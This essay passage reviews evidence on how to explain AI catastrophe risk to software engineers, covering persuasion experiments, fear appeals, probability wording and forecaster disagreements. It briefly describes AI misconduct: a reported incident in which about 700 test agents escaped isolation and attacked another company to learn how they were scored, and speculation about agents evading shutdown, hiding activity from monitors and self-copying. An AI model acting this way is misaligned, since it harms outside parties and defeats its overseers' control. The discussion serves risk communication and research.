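In the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 members of the American public read three articles in one session about catastrophic risks and other large harms from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was much stronger. The results were about 147,000 times as probable if opinion had shifted as if it had not, while the ratio for safety testing was about 37.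 The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about people losing control of AI, an outcome the articles described, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after.

### An hour of conversation

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented and discussed arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, including that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

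The researchers were split on both arguments. Some who disagreed expected engineers to solve these problems during normal development or catch them in testing. Others thought nobody would give a system an objective that caused them.

Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT launched later that year, so it cannot explain these answers. But there was no comparison group, and people may exaggerate the effect of a conversation when the interviewer asks about it. A lasting effect on their beliefs also does not necessarily mean they became more worried.

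In the interviews, thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them later gave an estimate of when it might. People who expected AGI were more likely to accept the arguments about its dangers. An engineer who thinks very capable AI is impossible has no reason to consider what it might do, so an explanation of the risks is likely to fail if it doesn't first address whether such AI is possible.

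Some of the researchers who did not want to work on these problems said they would first need to see examples in existing systems, and in 2022 there were few. Field also cites Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical argument.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a much longer test in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

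The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the sceptics. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

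Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute then asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

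This effect is small because people who start far apart can interpret the same finding differently. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks an alarming finding has a 20% chance of appearing. If the finding would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4%, its absence should lower the estimate to 0.4%, since 0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1%. Even after the alarming finding, the sceptic's estimate would be far below 25%.

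The deeper disagreement was about starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Yet the groups nearly agreed when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, which included extinction and any case in which AI halved the population or made most lives very bad. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Several sceptics also regarded a 1% chance of catastrophe this century as alarmingly high.

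Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a similar result from an earlier, larger project. Specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. Scholars in other fields can also be hard to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

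Only two of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project were specialists in the field, so the project is weak evidence of how a sceptical engineer would respond. The participants also knew the subject well by the end, and people who already know the arguments seem to be the hardest to persuade.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys before and after the event, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

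The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it. The changes depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
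| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* with Kestin, so he helped to measure the effect of his own talk. The survey was anonymous, but people who had just heard an hour-long talk may still have leaned towards the speaker's view. The survey had no comparison group. An audience that starts at 50% is also very different from a typical engineering department. The fall among experts amounts to two people.

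The pattern is still believable because it also appears in randomised experiments on other subjects. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a risk would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, the personal story made the risk feel closer than an expert's story did. But in the funding experiment, it changed policy views by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with the expert's story, among people who knew little about the issue, and by close to zero among the rest.

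Software engineers may be newcomers to the arguments about loss of control, even though they know AI well. Most of Field's experts understood machine learning but had never looked closely at those arguments. They might respond like those in the Harvard audience who were less familiar with the topic, though Field's own readings did not show this.

### Do warnings about extinction hide other harms?

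In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle answers the claim that a speculative risk deserves no discussion, but not the practical worry that discussing extinction makes people care less about bias, false information or lost jobs.

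*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that worry in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

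The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but rated those harms as more likely. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

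These results are good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. They do not show how editors allocate space or how legislators spend their time, both of which are limited. They therefore do not refute a sceptic's complaint that a parliamentary committee spent its only hearing on superintelligence.

### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to make people act. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts how Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to such messages in 1953. People stop paying attention, turn against the person warning them, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. People who warn engineers about AI catastrophe may recognise these reactions, but they can't tell from the reaction alone whether an engineer who plays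 down the threat is being defensive or has a good argument.

The communication scholar Kim Witte later proposed that people who take a threat seriously then ask whether they can do anything about it. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by deciding that the threat is not real. On this theory, engineers who hear that everyone may die and that nothing they do will matter have a motive to call the idea science fiction.

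The evidence supports only part of this theory. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so about 61% of people who received one scored above the median of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message included an effective action people could take. The theory also predicts that messages without such an action will sometimes make matters worse, but the analysis did not find this. A later meta-analysis of behaviour found no gain from telling people they were capable of acting.

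Researchers know much less about what people do after a frightening message than about what they say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

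Vaccination protects the person who chooses it, but nothing an engineer can do offers similar protection from AI catastrophe. Engineers can restrict what AI agents may access, report failures, refuse certain work or support regulation, but each of these would change the risk only slightly. The research therefore supports including an action when explaining the risk, but it is only a weak reason to expect much from doing so. The action should plausibly help, because a useless one would give false comfort.

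### Words and numbers

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI warned of "a real risk" of losing control, which one reader might take to mean 1% and another 40%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concludes from earlier reviews that each person tends to use a word such as "likely" consistently, but that people differ a good deal in what they mean by it. For one reader it means at least 50%, and for another at least 75%.

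The errors are also systematic. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* criticises the use of words alone, partly because readers overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites evidence that people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe. A writer who calls extinction "unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than intended.

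Putting a number next to a probability word helps readers interpret it as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how 924 people understood the scale that American intelligence analysts use. Some read the range inside the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open a table or hold the mouse over the word to see the range, and a control group saw only the word. Interpretations matched the intended range about two thirds of the time when it was in the sentence and about a third of the time in the control group. The other two formats helped little. On that scale a 10% chance is "very unlikely", while the Harvard questionnaire labelled the same chance "unlikely".

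A single probability can also mislead, because it doesn't show how little anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might reasonably answer 1 in 3, based on the visible sides. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, depending on the hidden sides. Lohn calls the lowest possible probability (1/6) Belief and the highest (4/6) Plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and it would disappear if someone saw the hidden sides.

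The 25% that the worried forecasters gave could reflect very different amounts of evidence. One expert might have firm evidence that amounts to 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have evidence worth 0.1% for it and 0.3% against, and know nothing about the remaining 99.6%. Both would answer 25%, because the ratio of evidence for and against is the same. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would still be guesses, because experts can't measure their own ignorance, but they would at least show whether two people who both answer 25% also agree on the strength of the evidence.

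### Periods and comparisons

A probability also needs to state the time period it covers, as Sunstein's seat-belt example showed. The forecasters in the 2023 project gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 200 for this century, but their estimates were close when they considered a thousand years and more kinds of harm.

Comparisons with other risks are harder to get right. Karger and others found that people who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates of existential risk, so a writer who begins with the odds of being struck by lightning will probably make AI seem safer. In 1988 Vincent Covello and others wrote a guide for the chemical industry that ranked kinds of risk comparison by how acceptable the public would find them. Emilie Roth and colleagues tested it in 1990 by asking four groups of people to judge 14 of its examples, and found no correlation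 between their judgments and the guide's ranking. Nobody has established which comparisons help engineers to understand a risk like AI catastrophe.

### An asteroid with a 3.1% chance

Astronomers have experience publishing small, changing probabilities of disaster. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was large enough to destroy a city. By late January the chance of a collision had passed 1%, and on 18 February 2025 NASA put it at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent.

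The chance rose before it fell because of how astronomers calculate it. Suppose they know only that on the critical day the asteroid will be somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every position equally likely. The Earth covers one width of it, so the chance of a collision is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 32 widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. Further observations may shorten the line to ten widths, and the chance then rises to 10% if the Earth is still on it or drops to zero if it is not.

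Astronomers also had a standard way to describe the danger, the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. The asteroid reached level 3, and the official description of that level includes the forecast that new observations will most likely return the object to 0. People who read it in January knew that the rating would probably drop.

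Almost nobody called the asteroid science fiction, though disaster films have used asteroids for decades and the chance of impact was lower than the typical AI researcher's estimate for AI catastrophe. This was probably because technical people understood how NASA had reached its figure and knew that telescopes would soon correct it. Nobody can derive the 5% estimate for AI from measurements, and no scheduled observation will reduce it to zero. A writer should not place the two figures side by side, because the comparison would make a survey answer seem as reliable as an orbit calculation. It is more useful to tell readers how people reached the estimate and what would change it.

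### A warning rewritten for software engineers

A typical vague warning is that AI could wipe out humanity, top experts are terrified, and we must act before it is too late. An engineer can't learn from it how this could happen, how likely it is or what evidence there is. The warning is also open to the complaint about drama that Field's readers made.

Facts seem to matter more than persuasive style. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. When the researchers told the system only to give relevant facts and counterarguments, without trying to persuade, belief still fell by more than half a standard deviation, about as much as in the standard version. Halving the length of the system's answers did not measurably weaken the effect, and only removing the facts did. A warning for engineers might therefore give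 relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade.

> Companies train AI agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and an agent can learn to get around obstacles, including access controls. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on hacking exercises in an environment that should have isolated them. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, most often to find out how the exercises were scored. Staff stopped the tests, and nobody was hurt. A more capable agent with access to more systems might hide what it was doing, or keep running after people tried to stop it. Nobody has measured how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future. In October 2023, the median estimate among AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, mostly with no deadline. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave a median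 of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Both surveys are old, and neither group had data on past AI catastrophes. These estimates should fall if companies keep containing more capable agents, year after year, in tests that outsiders run, and rise if agents hide their activity from monitors or regain access after a shutdown. People who deploy agents can reduce the risk by giving them only the access they need and keeping logs that the agents cannot edit.

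Some of the choices in this version rest on evidence, but most of that evidence is indirect.

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Facts in place of alarm | Experiments on conspiracy beliefs |
| A failure in a real system | Requests from AI researchers in Gates's interviews; no test of whether such examples change minds |
| No film imagery | One small study of a disaster film, and judgement |
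| Numbers in the sentence | Experiments on probability words |
| Two groups that disagree | Judgement |
| The fact that staff stopped the tests | Judgement |
| What would change the estimate | Judgement, and the practice of astronomers |
| An action at the end | Experiments on health messages, mostly about intentions |

The passage is weakest where it moves from the incident to the probability. The researchers were estimating the risk from AI in general, in 2023, three years before the break-in. A reader could easily take their 5% or 10% as the chance that an incident like this one gets out of hand, so a writer with more space should explain the difference. The passage also will not move everyone equally. An engineer who ignores risks below some threshold might treat 0.38% as zero.

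Nobody has tested this version against the vague one. An experimenter could randomly assign several hundred engineers to read one or the other, then ask them to estimate the risk and to explain what the passage claimed. The second question matters because a reader could become more worried while misunderstanding the argument.

### Is this manipulation?

A sceptic can object that choosing words for their effect on an audience is manipulative, and that advice of this kind serves people who have already decided what engineers should believe. The experiments partly support this objection. Reading five headlines with short introductions raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, though so few headlines give little evidence about the size of the risk. The system that Ashkinaze and colleagues built can make a distant danger feel personal whether or not the danger is real, and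 one of their demonstration scenarios is about gravity ceasing to work.

Personal stories and frightening images work equally well for false claims, so they don't help a reader judge whether a claim is true. Facts that a reader can check are better, though a writer can still mislead by choosing which ones to include. Leaving out the 0.38% and the sentence about staff stopping the tests would make the rewritten warning more frightening, but it would be manipulative even though every remaining sentence would be true.

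Writers can test each choice they make by asking whether they would be willing to explain it to readers. There is some evidence that such openness does little to weaken persuasion. In the conspiracy experiment, some participants were told in advance that the AI system would try to persuade them. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.6 points in the facts-only version, and the researchers could not detect any real weakening compared with the standard version. People may react worse when a human campaigner tries to change their minds about AI, but the result is a reason not to hide the aim.

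A more basic problem with the studies of AI risk is that they measure whether people became more worried, and nobody knows how worried people ought to be. A good explanation should make an engineer who is certain that AI can't kill everyone more worried, and should just as readily make one who is certain that it will less worried. None of the studies was designed to check for this. The researchers could have scored how well participants understood both sides, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it had its two groups summarise each other's arguments.

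### Do repeated warnings wear out trust?

People who hear many warnings and see no disaster may stop listening. Tornado warnings offer a good test of this, because many are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

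Experiments suggest that stating probabilities can partly offset the harm done by false alarms. A forecast of a 30% chance of ice is not a false alarm if no ice forms. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer forecast. Advice with many false alarms reduced trust and led to worse decisions, though modest changes in the false-alarm rate made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

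The same reasoning applies to AI, although road salters get feedback every night and people who forecast catastrophe do not. Suppose an engineer trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 while the other gives 5%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.95, so the engineer's trust in the first should fall from 50% to about 34%. If both make the same forecasts for another period and it also passes quietly, that trust should fall to about 22%. A quiet period barely counts against the 5% forecast, which implied that one was likely.

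Warnings without a number or a date can't be checked against what happens, so people may judge them by mood. An engineer who has heard for ten years that the end could come soon will probably count those warnings as false alarms, whatever the speakers meant. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years will lose credibility, and should, if they give a date and the catastrophe doesn't happen by then. But if they leave the date out to protect themselves, they withhold the part of the forecast that matters most to anyone deciding what to do.
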